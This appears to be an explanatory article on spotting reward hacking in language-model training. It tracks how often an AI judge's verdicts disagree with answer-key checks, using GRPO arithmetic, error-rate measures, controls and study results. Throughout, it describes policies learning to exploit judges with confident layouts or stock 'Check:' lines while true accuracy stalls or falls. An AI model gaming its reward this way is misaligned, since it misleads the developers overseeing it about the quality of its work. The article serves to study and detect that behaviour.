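# Comparing judge scores with verified answers to detect reward hacking during training

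## Why a judge's scores are compared with known answers

In reinforcement learning, a program makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-reward attempts become more likely. Developers use this method in the later stages of building large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. They call the model being trained the policy.

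What the policy learns depends on where its reward comes from. For a school math problem, a short program can compare the policy's answer with the known one. No such program exists for a request to reword an awkward letter, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, score the response. Many training runs contain both kinds of task. Judges make mistakes, and training can push a policy toward text that scores well with the judge without being any better. To look for this, a training team can also run the judge on tasks with known answers and log how often it rates a wrong answer highly or a right answer poorly. Growing disagreement seems to be a warning sign, but it is harder to say whether the sign is reliable, because of how the rewards work.

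### From scores to training updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The policy answers the same question several times, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. A check against the known answer gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The update makes the first response more likely and the other three less likely. If a judge replaces the check and also accepts the second response, which is wrong, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update now reinforces the wrong response as strongly as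 the right one, and the right one's advantage has fallen from 1.73 to 1.

Only reward differences among responses to the same question affect training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on a response's value relative to its peers. So a judge that adds the same bonus to all four responses changes nothing, and a group in which every response has the same reward provides no training signal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of language models, describes a GRPO variant that drops such groups. The variant also skips the division by the standard deviation, because that step inflates the advantages on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Judge errors therefore steer training only when they favor some responses to a question over others.

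### Tasks with an answer key, and tasks without one

An answer checker is a program that compares a response with the known answer. Verified correctness means the checker's verdict, not the judge's. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string matching for one family of questions, a tool that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions for another, and execution against test cases for code. For trivia and medical questions, a small language model compared the response with the true answer and replied yes or no. All of these methods can err. For example, exact string matching marks "0.5" wrong if the known answer is written as "1/2".

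Checkers also need problems with known answers, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of automatic scoring methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained only on such problems. Rules set its rewards by comparing math answers with known results, running code against test cases, and checking formatting. R1-Zero became strong at reasoning but remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. For its successor, DeepSeek added general requests, which reward models (neural networks trained on preference data to output a score) rated for helpfulness and safety. *Olmo 3* describes a similar mix of training data but uses a judge for general chat, which makes up about a fifth of its 104,869 prompts. Rules check the math, test cases check the code, and small functions check whether responses obey constraints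 in the instructions. The judge scores chat responses from 0 to 1 and is given a reference answer when one exists.

Asking a judge for one overall number leaves it to the judge to decide what matters. A rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, takes some of that decision away. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each question from a reference answer, then had a judge mark every criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

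rubric score = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Two essential criteria have a weight of 1.0 each: the response must apply the right formula, and it must recommend about 150 mEq. Three important criteria have a weight of 0.7 each and cover the arithmetic, the use of the patient's data and the reason for correcting only partially at first. An optional remark has a weight of 0.3, and a warning against overcorrection has a weight of 0.9. A response that meets every criterion except the right dose, which matters most to the patient, therefore scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81.

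Gunjal and colleagues note that an answer check is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. They also trained policies without rubrics, on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations graded against physicians' criteria, the policy scored 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer during training and 23.9% when it did not. *ExpRL* (2026) isolates the same effect by holding the responses fixed and changing only what the judge receives. Removing the reference made the judge worse at telling good responses from bad, and giving it a reference from a different problem often made the reward unreliable.

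A judge with a reference answer can compare a solution with it. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that without a reference, a judge that only looks at a finished answer scores its plausibility. The judges in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, received a math problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward came from how strongly the judge's output favored "Yes" over "No", and the judge did not have to solve the problem to produce it.

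### The mixed reward

A training team can combine the two sources of reward in a single number:

R = w × correct + (1 − w) × rubric score

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 according to the answer checker, the rubric score lies between 0 and 1, and the weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the checker counts. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a blend of this kind to train models that answer questions about images, reasoning that the answer term keeps the reward tied to success at the task while the rubric identifies the parts of a response that support that success. When a task has no known answer, the judge's score is the whole reward. The term "reward mix" covers both the weights a team chooses for the formula and the share of each kind of task in the training run.

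If the checker's term has weight w and the rubric score has weight 1 − w, a wrong response gets a higher total reward than a right one when its rubric score is higher by more than w/(1 − w). At w = 0.3 that margin is about 0.43, so a wrong response with a rubric score of 0.9 (total 0.63) scores higher than a right one with 0.4 (total 0.58). At w = 0.5 or above, no wrong response can get a higher total than a right response to the same question.

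This protection fails when all the responses in a group are wrong. "Correct" is then 0 for each of them, so the rubric score alone determines which wrong response the update reinforces. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor (1 − w), so the judge affects the update as strongly at w = 0.9 as at w = 0.1. Such groups are common on hard questions.

### Reward hacking

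*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as "a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences". Comparing the judge's scores with known answers is meant to catch a narrower problem, exploitation, in which training raises the judge's score through features that the judge favors but that do not improve the answer.

Reward hacking can arise without any intention to deceive. Some of the policy's wrong responses happen to have a feature that the judge scores well, such as a confident line-by-line layout. GRPO makes similar responses more common in the next round of sampling, and the process repeats. Wang describes training as exploiting a region of false positives that the judge has before any training against it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied a related pattern called reward-model overoptimization, in which pushing up a proxy score first improves true quality and then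 reduces it.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. In the last reinforcement learning stage, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

Reward hacking can come from the rubric as well as from the judge's reading of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one case, the training judge credits a response with meeting criteria that stronger judges say it does not meet. In the other, the rubric omits something important, so even strong judges who apply it prefer responses that judges without the rubric rate as worse overall.

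### Four outcomes, and what to watch

When a task has a known answer, each response gets one verdict from the checker and one from the judge. A judge usually returns a number, so the team sets a cut-off above which a response counts as accepted. The two verdicts can combine in four ways, which the table illustrates with an invented question about when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. The right answer is 16:15.

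| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | "95 minutes is 1 h 35 min. 14:40 plus 1 h 35 min is 16:15." | "Quarter past four." The response has no working, and the judge marks it down for that. |
| Answer is wrong | "95 minutes is 1 h 35 min. 14:40 plus an hour is 15:40, and 35 minutes more is 16:05." | "95 minutes is roughly an hour, so 15:40." |

Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. Wang gives an example in which a response correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters, several times the size of the policy, accepted it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports the opposite error, in a judge that rejected 8.9% of one policy's right answers to factual questions and 11.2% of another's. Exploitation, as defined above, appears among the wrong answers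 that the judge accepts. Rejecting right answers is a different fault, because the reward then fails to reinforce good work and may teach the policy to avoid whatever led to the rejection.

The diagnostic is to log the judge's and the answer key's verdicts on known-answer tasks throughout training and track how their disagreement changes. The change matters more than the level because every judge disagrees with the key to some extent before training starts. *Rubric Dropout*, which compares the training judge with a stronger judge rather than with known answers, argues that a fixed bias shifts a judge's score curve by a constant, so it cannot make the two judges' curves drift apart.

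In a clear example of the method, Zhou added an exact-match check to every question, which the judge never saw and which did not affect the reward. A small model was trained on grade-school math problems and judged its own answers. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy on the hidden check stayed at about 20%. The judge's scores alone would have given no sign of a problem. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary training.

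A team can do the same inside a mixed run by setting aside some known-answer tasks as an audit set. The judge scores the responses to these tasks for monitoring, and its scores don't count toward the reward.

### What the diagnostic takes for granted

Reading a rise in the disagreement as a warning of reward hacking takes two assumptions.

The number of wrong answers the judge appears to accept can rise during training for reasons other than exploitation. If the policy starts to write "forty-one" where it used to write "41", a crude checker will count right answers as wrong, and the judge will seem to accept more wrong answers even though it has been right each time. Accuracy may also fall for reasons unconnected with the judge, for example because responses grow too long and hit a length limit. The judge then accepts more wrong answers even if it accepts the same proportion of them as before.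 To deal with this, Zhou and Wang both ran a control that used the same training recipe with the answer key as the reward. If the disagreement grows under the judge's reward and stays flat under the key's, the judge's reward is the likely cause. This control requires another training run.

The other assumption is that results on known-answer tasks are informative about tasks that only the judge can score. Teams worry about the judge-only tasks, since they could simply reward correct answers on the others. Results on the two kinds of task may be connected, because both involve the same policy and often the same judge. But known-answer tasks are mostly math, code and short factual questions, and the features that raise a judge's score on a proof may have little to do with those that raise it on medical advice. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a rubric, completeness improved, but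 factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. Of these changes, an answer key could reveal only the loss of correctness.

The set-up of the run can also make the judge's performance on known-answer tasks a poor guide to its performance on open-ended tasks. If the judge sees the reference answer only on known-answer tasks, it will be more accurate there than on the open-ended tasks. A team that wants to learn about the judge on open-ended tasks therefore has to hide the reference answers from it on the audit set as well. And if the known-answer tasks reward verified correctness, that reward discourages exploitation on the tasks where the team is looking for it. Nothing comparable discourages it on the judge-only tasks, so the logged disagreement could stay flat while the judge's scores on those tasks rise because the policy is exploiting the judge.

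## How the disagreement is measured, and how the numbers can mislead

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions with known answers and gets 400 of them right. The judge accepts 360 of the 400 right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. These counts give several measures of disagreement, which do not always rise and fall together during training.

### From counts to rates

Verified accuracy (a) is the share of responses that the answer checker marks right, here 0.40. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, here 180 out of 600, or 0.30. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses that the judge rejects, here 40 out of 400, or 0.10.

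The acceptance rate is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. A fraction a of the responses is right, and the judge accepts 1 − FNR of those. The remaining 1 − a is wrong, and the judge accepts a share of those equal to the FPR. So

acceptance rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

which gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54. Subtracting the accuracy gives the acceptance gap:

acceptance gap = acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

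Here the gap is 0.18 − 0.04 = +0.14. The first term is the share of all responses that the judge wrongly accepted, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejected. Because the gap subtracts one kind of error from the other, the two can cancel. The total disagreement is their sum, 0.22.

Zhou derives a ceiling from the same formula. The FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative, so

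acceptance gap ≤ 1 − a

The gap cannot exceed the policy's error rate, which it reaches when the judge accepts every answer. That limit is 0.60 for a policy with 40% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95% accuracy. A small gap is therefore weak reassurance when the policy is good at the task. In one of Zhou's runs, with a starting accuracy of 84%, the gap was only 0.086 although the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

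The phantom rate is the share of accepted responses that are wrong:

phantom rate = (1 − a) × FPR / acceptance rate

The phantom rate in the example is 0.18 / 0.54, or one in three. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, this is the share of rewarded responses that did not deserve the reward. Estimating it takes little work, since a team only has to check the responses that the judge accepted. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a phantom rate of 85% in a run that had gone wrong, using a rough check for whether the response contained the known answer. One of the normal runs in the same comparison had a phantom rate of 33%, but that was only two responses out of six, because the judge had accepted just 4% of that policy's answers to 150 questions.

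### A judge that never changes

Now keep the judge's error rates at 0.30 and 0.10 and change only the accuracy.

| Verified accuracy | Acceptance rate | Acceptance gap | Phantom rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the same error rates to show that the raw acceptance rate overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The two are equal at an accuracy of FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 0.75 here, but even then the judge is wrong about 15% of the responses.

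If a team moves the policy from questions it gets right 40% of the time to questions it gets right 20% of the time, the gap widens from 0.14 to 0.22. Only the difficulty has changed, but the team could mistake the wider gap for a sign of exploitation. If the policy instead improves from 40% to 80%, the gap vanishes, even though the judge still accepts 30% of wrong answers and the policy can still exploit whatever weakness causes those errors.

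The gap can shrink even while the policy is exploiting the judge. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.70 because the policy is learning to solve the verified tasks, and the FPR rises from 0.30 to 0.50 because it is also learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. The gap falls from 0.14 to 0.08, and the phantom rate falls from 0.33 to 0.19. A team watching only these two numbers would conclude that the judge was becoming more reliable.

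This complicates the argument in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed bias merely shifts a judge's curve by a constant. That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every score. A judge that accepts or rejects makes different errors on right and wrong answers, so its bias changes as the mix of right and wrong answers changes. A weaker version of the argument does survive. The acceptance rate can also be written as

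acceptance rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × a

The factor 1 − FPR − FNR is called Youden's J, and for this judge it is 0.60. As long as J is positive and the error rates stay the same, acceptance and accuracy move in the same direction. If acceptance rises while accuracy falls, the error rates must have changed, though the formula doesn't show why. With this judge's error rates held constant, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises acceptance by 6 points, so any larger rise needs another explanation.

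J also matters for training because it equals the difference between the average reward for a right answer and the average reward for a wrong one, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. When J is 0, the judge's verdicts carry no information about correctness, whatever the acceptance rate.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

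Since the formula links acceptance to accuracy, it can be solved for accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Epidemiologists use this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In a mixed run, a team could measure the judge's error rates on the audit set and use them to estimate the true success rate on similar tasks that have no answer key. With an acceptance rate of 0.54, the formula correctly gives a true success rate of 0.40.

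Estimating accuracy from the judge's acceptance rate fails when the policy exploits the judge, because the judge's false positive rate (FPR) rises. If the FPR has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, while the true positive rate is still 0.90 and accuracy is still 0.40, the judge accepts 66% of the responses. A team that uses the old FPR estimates accuracy at 0.60 and sees a 20-point gain, although accuracy has not changed.

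Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the proportion of right answers changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests that condition on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Two models answered the questions, and the same judges graded both. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. On math, the judge's error rates differed less between the models, but the shared correction still showed a clear difference between them when they were practically tied.

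Fiedler compared two finished models and trained neither. But a policy also changes between step 0 and step 500, so a team monitoring training has no more reason to assume that the judge scores both versions in the same way than it would for Fiedler's two models.

### Why the false-positive rate is better, and still ambiguous

Unlike the gap and the phantom rate, the FPR is computed only over wrong answers, so a change in accuracy alone does not move it. In the table above, it would be 0.30 in every row. It also counts exactly the errors in which exploitation appears. If a team can monitor only one number, the FPR is probably the right one.

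The FPR at the start of training, however, is a poor guide to how exploitable the judge is. Suppose two judges both have an FPR of 0.30. The first errs at random, so any wrong answer has a 30% chance of acceptance however the policy words it, and training cannot raise this rate. The second accepts every wrong answer that ends with a line such as "Check: this is consistent", and 30% of the policy's wrong answers initially end that way. If training teaches the policy to end every answer like that, the FPR rises to 1. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, and conclude that the type of error affects training more than the error rate does.

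Much of the mathematics of noisy rewards assumes that errors are random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the scorer as a channel that flips correct verdicts at two fixed rates. They note that real errors can depend on content, as when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely, and treat the two rates as averages over such cases. The formulas in this section are accounting identities, so they hold for both kinds of error, but predictions made from them hold only if the error rates stay constant.

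A rise in the FPR is also ambiguous. As a policy improves, it tends to stop making its crudest mistakes, and the wrong answers that remain may be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) measured this with 15 models that answered questions in math, general knowledge and logical reasoning and graded one another's answers without a reference. The graders accepted more of the wrong answers from stronger models, while those models' right answers were only slightly easier to recognize. The study did not train any of the models against the graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger effect in another reference-free grader, whose FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it graded got stronger. If the FPR rose like that during training, it would look like a clear case of exploitation.

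### Rival explanations and their controls

Subtler errors are one of five ordinary reasons why the judge may seem to accept more wrong answers. Each needs its own control.

| Rival explanation | How it arises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | The training data move on to harder or different questions | Use the same audit questions at every checkpoint |
| Subtler errors | The policy improves, and its remaining mistakes look more plausible | Repeat the run with only the answer key as reward, and have the judge score those responses for comparison |
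| Checker mistakes | The policy writes answers in a new form, and the checker marks right ones wrong | Have a person reread a sample of responses that the judge accepted and the checker rejected |
| Changed judge | A provider updates the model, someone edits its prompt, or the policy acts as its own judge | Save some responses from step 0 and score them again later, or keep a frozen copy of the judge |
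| Sampling noise | The audit contains few wrong answers | Compute an interval, and wait for the rise to persist |

Using a fixed set of questions doesn't fully control for difficulty, because the policy gets different questions wrong as training proceeds. For example, an audit set might contain 100 word problems and 100 geometry problems, with a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers to the word problems and 50% of wrong answers to the geometry problems throughout training. At the start, the policy misses 60 word problems and 80 geometry problems, so the judge accepts 12 + 40 = 52 of 140 wrong answers, an FPR of 0.37. Later, the policy misses 10 and 70, so the judge accepts 2 + 35 = 37 of 80, and the FPR rises to 0.46. A team can avoid this by computing the rate separately for each type of question, or only on questions that the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints.

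Harder prompts also raise the false negative rate (FNR), the share of right answers the grader rejects. In *Variation in Verification*, difficulty mainly changed how often graders recognized right answers and had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a grader that rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Harder prompts therefore raise the gap by lowering accuracy but reduce it by raising the FNR, so the net change could go either way.

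Checker mistakes can raise the judge's apparent false positive rate (FPR) even if the checker gets no worse. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, which is close to the rates Gupta and Joshi cite for one rule-based checker. Suppose also that the judge always accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. At a true accuracy of 0.40, the checker rejects 64% of all responses, made up of 60% that are wrong and 4% that are right. The judge accepts 18% and 3.6% of all responses from these two groups, so the apparent FPR is 21.6 / 64, or 0.34. At a true accuracy of 0.80, the two groups shrink to 20% and grow to 8%, the judge accepts 6% and 7.2%, and the apparent FPR is 13.2 / 28, or 0.47. The apparent FPR has risen 13 points although neither the judge nor the checker has changed. Rereading the disputed answers therefore matters more late in training,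 when true errors are scarce. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had rejected, and found that 5.7% were the checker's fault, most of them in a single configuration.

The most informative control is a comparison run trained with the answer key as the reward. Because only the reward differs, it accounts for subtler errors, longer responses and any other effects of training that don't depend on the judge. In Zhou's version, the gap moved by less than 0.01. This run often reaches higher accuracy than the run trained with the judge, and its remaining errors may then be subtler, so it is fairer to compare the two at equal accuracy than at equal steps. In a mixed run, some tasks can be scored only by the judge, and dropping them from the control changes the training data as well as the reward.

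None of these controls shows what the judge is responding to. To test whether it is responding to style, a team can have another model change the headings, layout and tone of saved responses while leaving the reasoning and final answer alone, then have the judge score them again. If acceptance drops once the style that training added is gone, the judge was rewarding that style. Responses from step 0 need the same treatment, because a rewrite can change any response's score. Su found that reformatting raised the scores even of policies that had not exploited the judge. The team also has to check that the rewriting did not change the final answers.

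A null result is less informative, because it can occur even when the judge is being exploited. Zhou's exploited answers were shorter than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic itself, so rewriting their style would probably not make them much less acceptable to the judge.

### Rubric scores need a cut-off

So far the judge has either accepted or rejected each answer. When it gives rubric scores instead, the team's choice of cut-off can create or hide a rise in the measured disagreement.

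Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, three wrong ones score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.55. The judge accepts one of the three wrong answers. If the judge later adds 0.1 to every score, the wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and it accepts two of them, so the false positive rate doubles. But a uniform bonus has no effect under GRPO, so the change creates no new incentive in training.

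The AUC (area under the curve) does not change when all scores shift by the same amount. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In the example, the right answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.78 both before and after the shift.

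The AUC can also mislead when it is computed over all questions pooled together. A judge that gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones will have a good AUC, because the right answers are mostly on the easy questions. Yet it may be unable to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the only comparison GRPO uses. Comparing only answers to the same question solves this but leaves out questions on which every response is wrong, so the average judge score on those is worth logging too.

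Wang fixes the cut-off before training, at the score that lets through 80% of right answers, and leaves it there. The FPR at later steps then becomes a "fooled fraction":

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

The fooled fraction is the rise in the judge's FPR from its starting value, divided by the largest rise possible. If the FPR starts at 0.30, a later FPR of 0.51 gives a fooled fraction of 0.3, and 0.65 gives 0.5. Wang defines onset, the step at which exploitation begins, as the first time this fraction passes a set threshold in two consecutive windows of five steps. With a threshold of 0.5, several runs under the strongest judge never had an onset, because the fraction levelled off just below it. A threshold of 0.3 detects the exploitation in such runs.

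### When a wrong answer deserves a good score

A more awkward problem is that rubrics often give credit for method. In the example from Wang's study, the response correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31. Under a rubric with equally weighted criteria for the 8, the 28 and the total of 41, it deserves 0.67. If a policy at first gets only one of the intermediate numbers right and later gets both, but keeps getting the total wrong, its score on wrong answers rises from 0.33 to 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, the FPR jumps from 0 to 1, even though the judge has applied the rubric perfectly and the policy has learned something useful.

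One remedy is to set the cut-off above the highest score a wrong answer can get if the judge marks it correctly. If the criterion for the final answer carries a share s of the total weight, that score is 1 − s. It is 0.67 for the pictures rubric, and 0.81 for the sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier, where the dose had a weight of 1.0 out of 5.3. A wrong answer above that score must have received credit for its final answer. But such a strict cut-off also excludes many right answers with untidy working. Where the judge marks each criterion separately, it is simpler to log the mark for the final answer and compare it with the key.

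Marks for method have no answer key, so *Rubric Dropout* checks them with a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracks an overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues use a reference panel, a group of stronger judges whose majority vote is treated as correct. They look at criteria that the training judge has newly begun to credit and count how many the panel rejects. This separates real improvement from exploitation, which happen together as the reward rises. Before any training, their weaker training judge already disagreed with the panel on 18–24% of verdicts and their stronger training judge on 8%, so they plot only how much the rejection rate has grown since the first 25 training iterations. The panel can also be wrong, so its rejections are evidence of exploitation only to the extent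 that it judges the responses produced by training better than the training judge does.

Partial credit can also raise the FNR, because a judge may give a low score to a response that reaches the right answer by faulty steps. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, rewarding such a response is a false positive. Whether the judge or the answer key is wrong therefore depends on what the team meant to reward.

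### How much 200 wrong answers can tell

With n independent wrong answers, the standard error of the false positive rate (FPR) is the square root of FPR × (1 − FPR) / n. For a rate of 0.30 and 200 wrong answers, it is √(0.21 / 200), or about 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.36. For two checkpoints with 200 wrong answers each, the 95% margin on the difference between their rates is about ±0.09, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.38 could be chance.

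That calculation gives too narrow an interval for training logs, which usually contain several responses to each question. If the judge accepts one wrong answer to a question, it is likely to accept similar ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight responses, though shared question difficulty may explain part of it. If a judge's errors were as strongly correlated, 200 wrong answers from 25 questions would carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 42, independent ones, and the interval would widen to about ±0.14. Using more questions with fewer responses each would help, as would using the same questions at both checkpoints, since much of the variation between questions then cancels.

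Scoring the same responses repeatedly does not show how much the acceptance rate depends on the choice of questions. Su had the judge grade one set of answers to 150 questions five times, and the rate varied by about one percentage point. The judge was therefore consistent, but a different 150 questions could still have changed the rate by several points.

Testing every checkpoint also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 50 checks will produce about one on average. Requiring two alarms in a row, as Wang does, reduces the expected number to about 0.03 if the checks are independent. Each of Wang's windows covers 320 responses, of which about 160 to 250 are wrong at the start of training, so the uncertainty in a single window is close to the figures above.

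The FPR estimate also becomes less precise as the policy improves, because fewer of its answers are wrong. Collecting 200 wrong answers takes about 330 responses at 40% accuracy, 1,000 at 80% and 4,000 at 95%. An audit set that was large enough at the start may contain too few wrong answers by the end to measure the FPR. To avoid changing the questions midway, the team would have to include harder ones from the beginning.

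## Training runs in which the judge never sees the answer key

Three studies trained policies solely on the verdicts of a judge that had no access to the answer key. They used the key only to measure the results, so nothing in the reward corrected the judge's mistakes.

### The three set-ups

Wang first trained two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, each on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps on other GSM8K problems, sampling eight responses to each of eight problems per step. A judge with fixed parameters supplied the reward. Wang combined the policies with eight judges, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, in twelve pairings and ran each pairing two to four times, for a total of 42 runs.

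Zhou used one model as both policy and judge. In the main experiment, a 4B model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them without reference answers, and trained on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each run had two rounds, after which Zhou scored the model's answers to 1,319 held-out GSM8K questions against the answer key.

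In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used much larger models. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on another model's verdicts. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the team kept half of them for validation. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in the solution's favor. The judge could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as the team intended, because they wanted to study a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

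In all three studies, the basic reward is only the judge's verdict (w = 0 in the mixed-reward formula). None of them measures how adding verified rewards to the same run would change the exploitation. Each judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, so the results are little evidence about rubrics that give partial credit. The policies in Wang's and Zhou's experiments have at most 14B parameters, which is small compared with the models that companies deploy, and the speed and size of the effects may differ in larger models.

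### Acceptance rises while accuracy stalls or falls

The table gives Wang's results for the 0.5B policy. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on 200 held-out problems at steps 0 and 150. The FPR is measured on randomly sampled answers at the start and in steps 101–150. Onset is the typical step at which the fooled fraction crosses a threshold of 0.3.

| Judge | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | FPR | Onset (step) |
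|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 49 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 13 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 23 |

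Under the 3B judge, the acceptance gap widened from 0.24 to 0.66. The fooled fraction is (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.81, so training used up about four-fifths of the room for exploitation that the judge left at the start. Onset came at step 17, after only about 1,100 responses. Under the 7B judge, the fooled fraction levelled off at only 0.37, and accuracy on the held-out problems did not change. The FPR still nearly tripled, so the disagreement can rise sharply without any loss of accuracy.

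In Zhou's main run, the judge's FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Its overall acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but it accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, so the extra acceptances were wrong answers. Zhou also ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed between runs. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, neither rose. A single run without a rise in FPR is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

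In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, the larger policy's accuracy rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept climbing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained on a lone judge came to exploit it. They suspect that strong enough optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training process counteracts this. That is a hypothesis, and the two Gemma runs without clear exploitation suggest that the outcome depends on how strong the optimization is.

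To follow the judge's reliability during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It summarizes all four outcomes in one number. If TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

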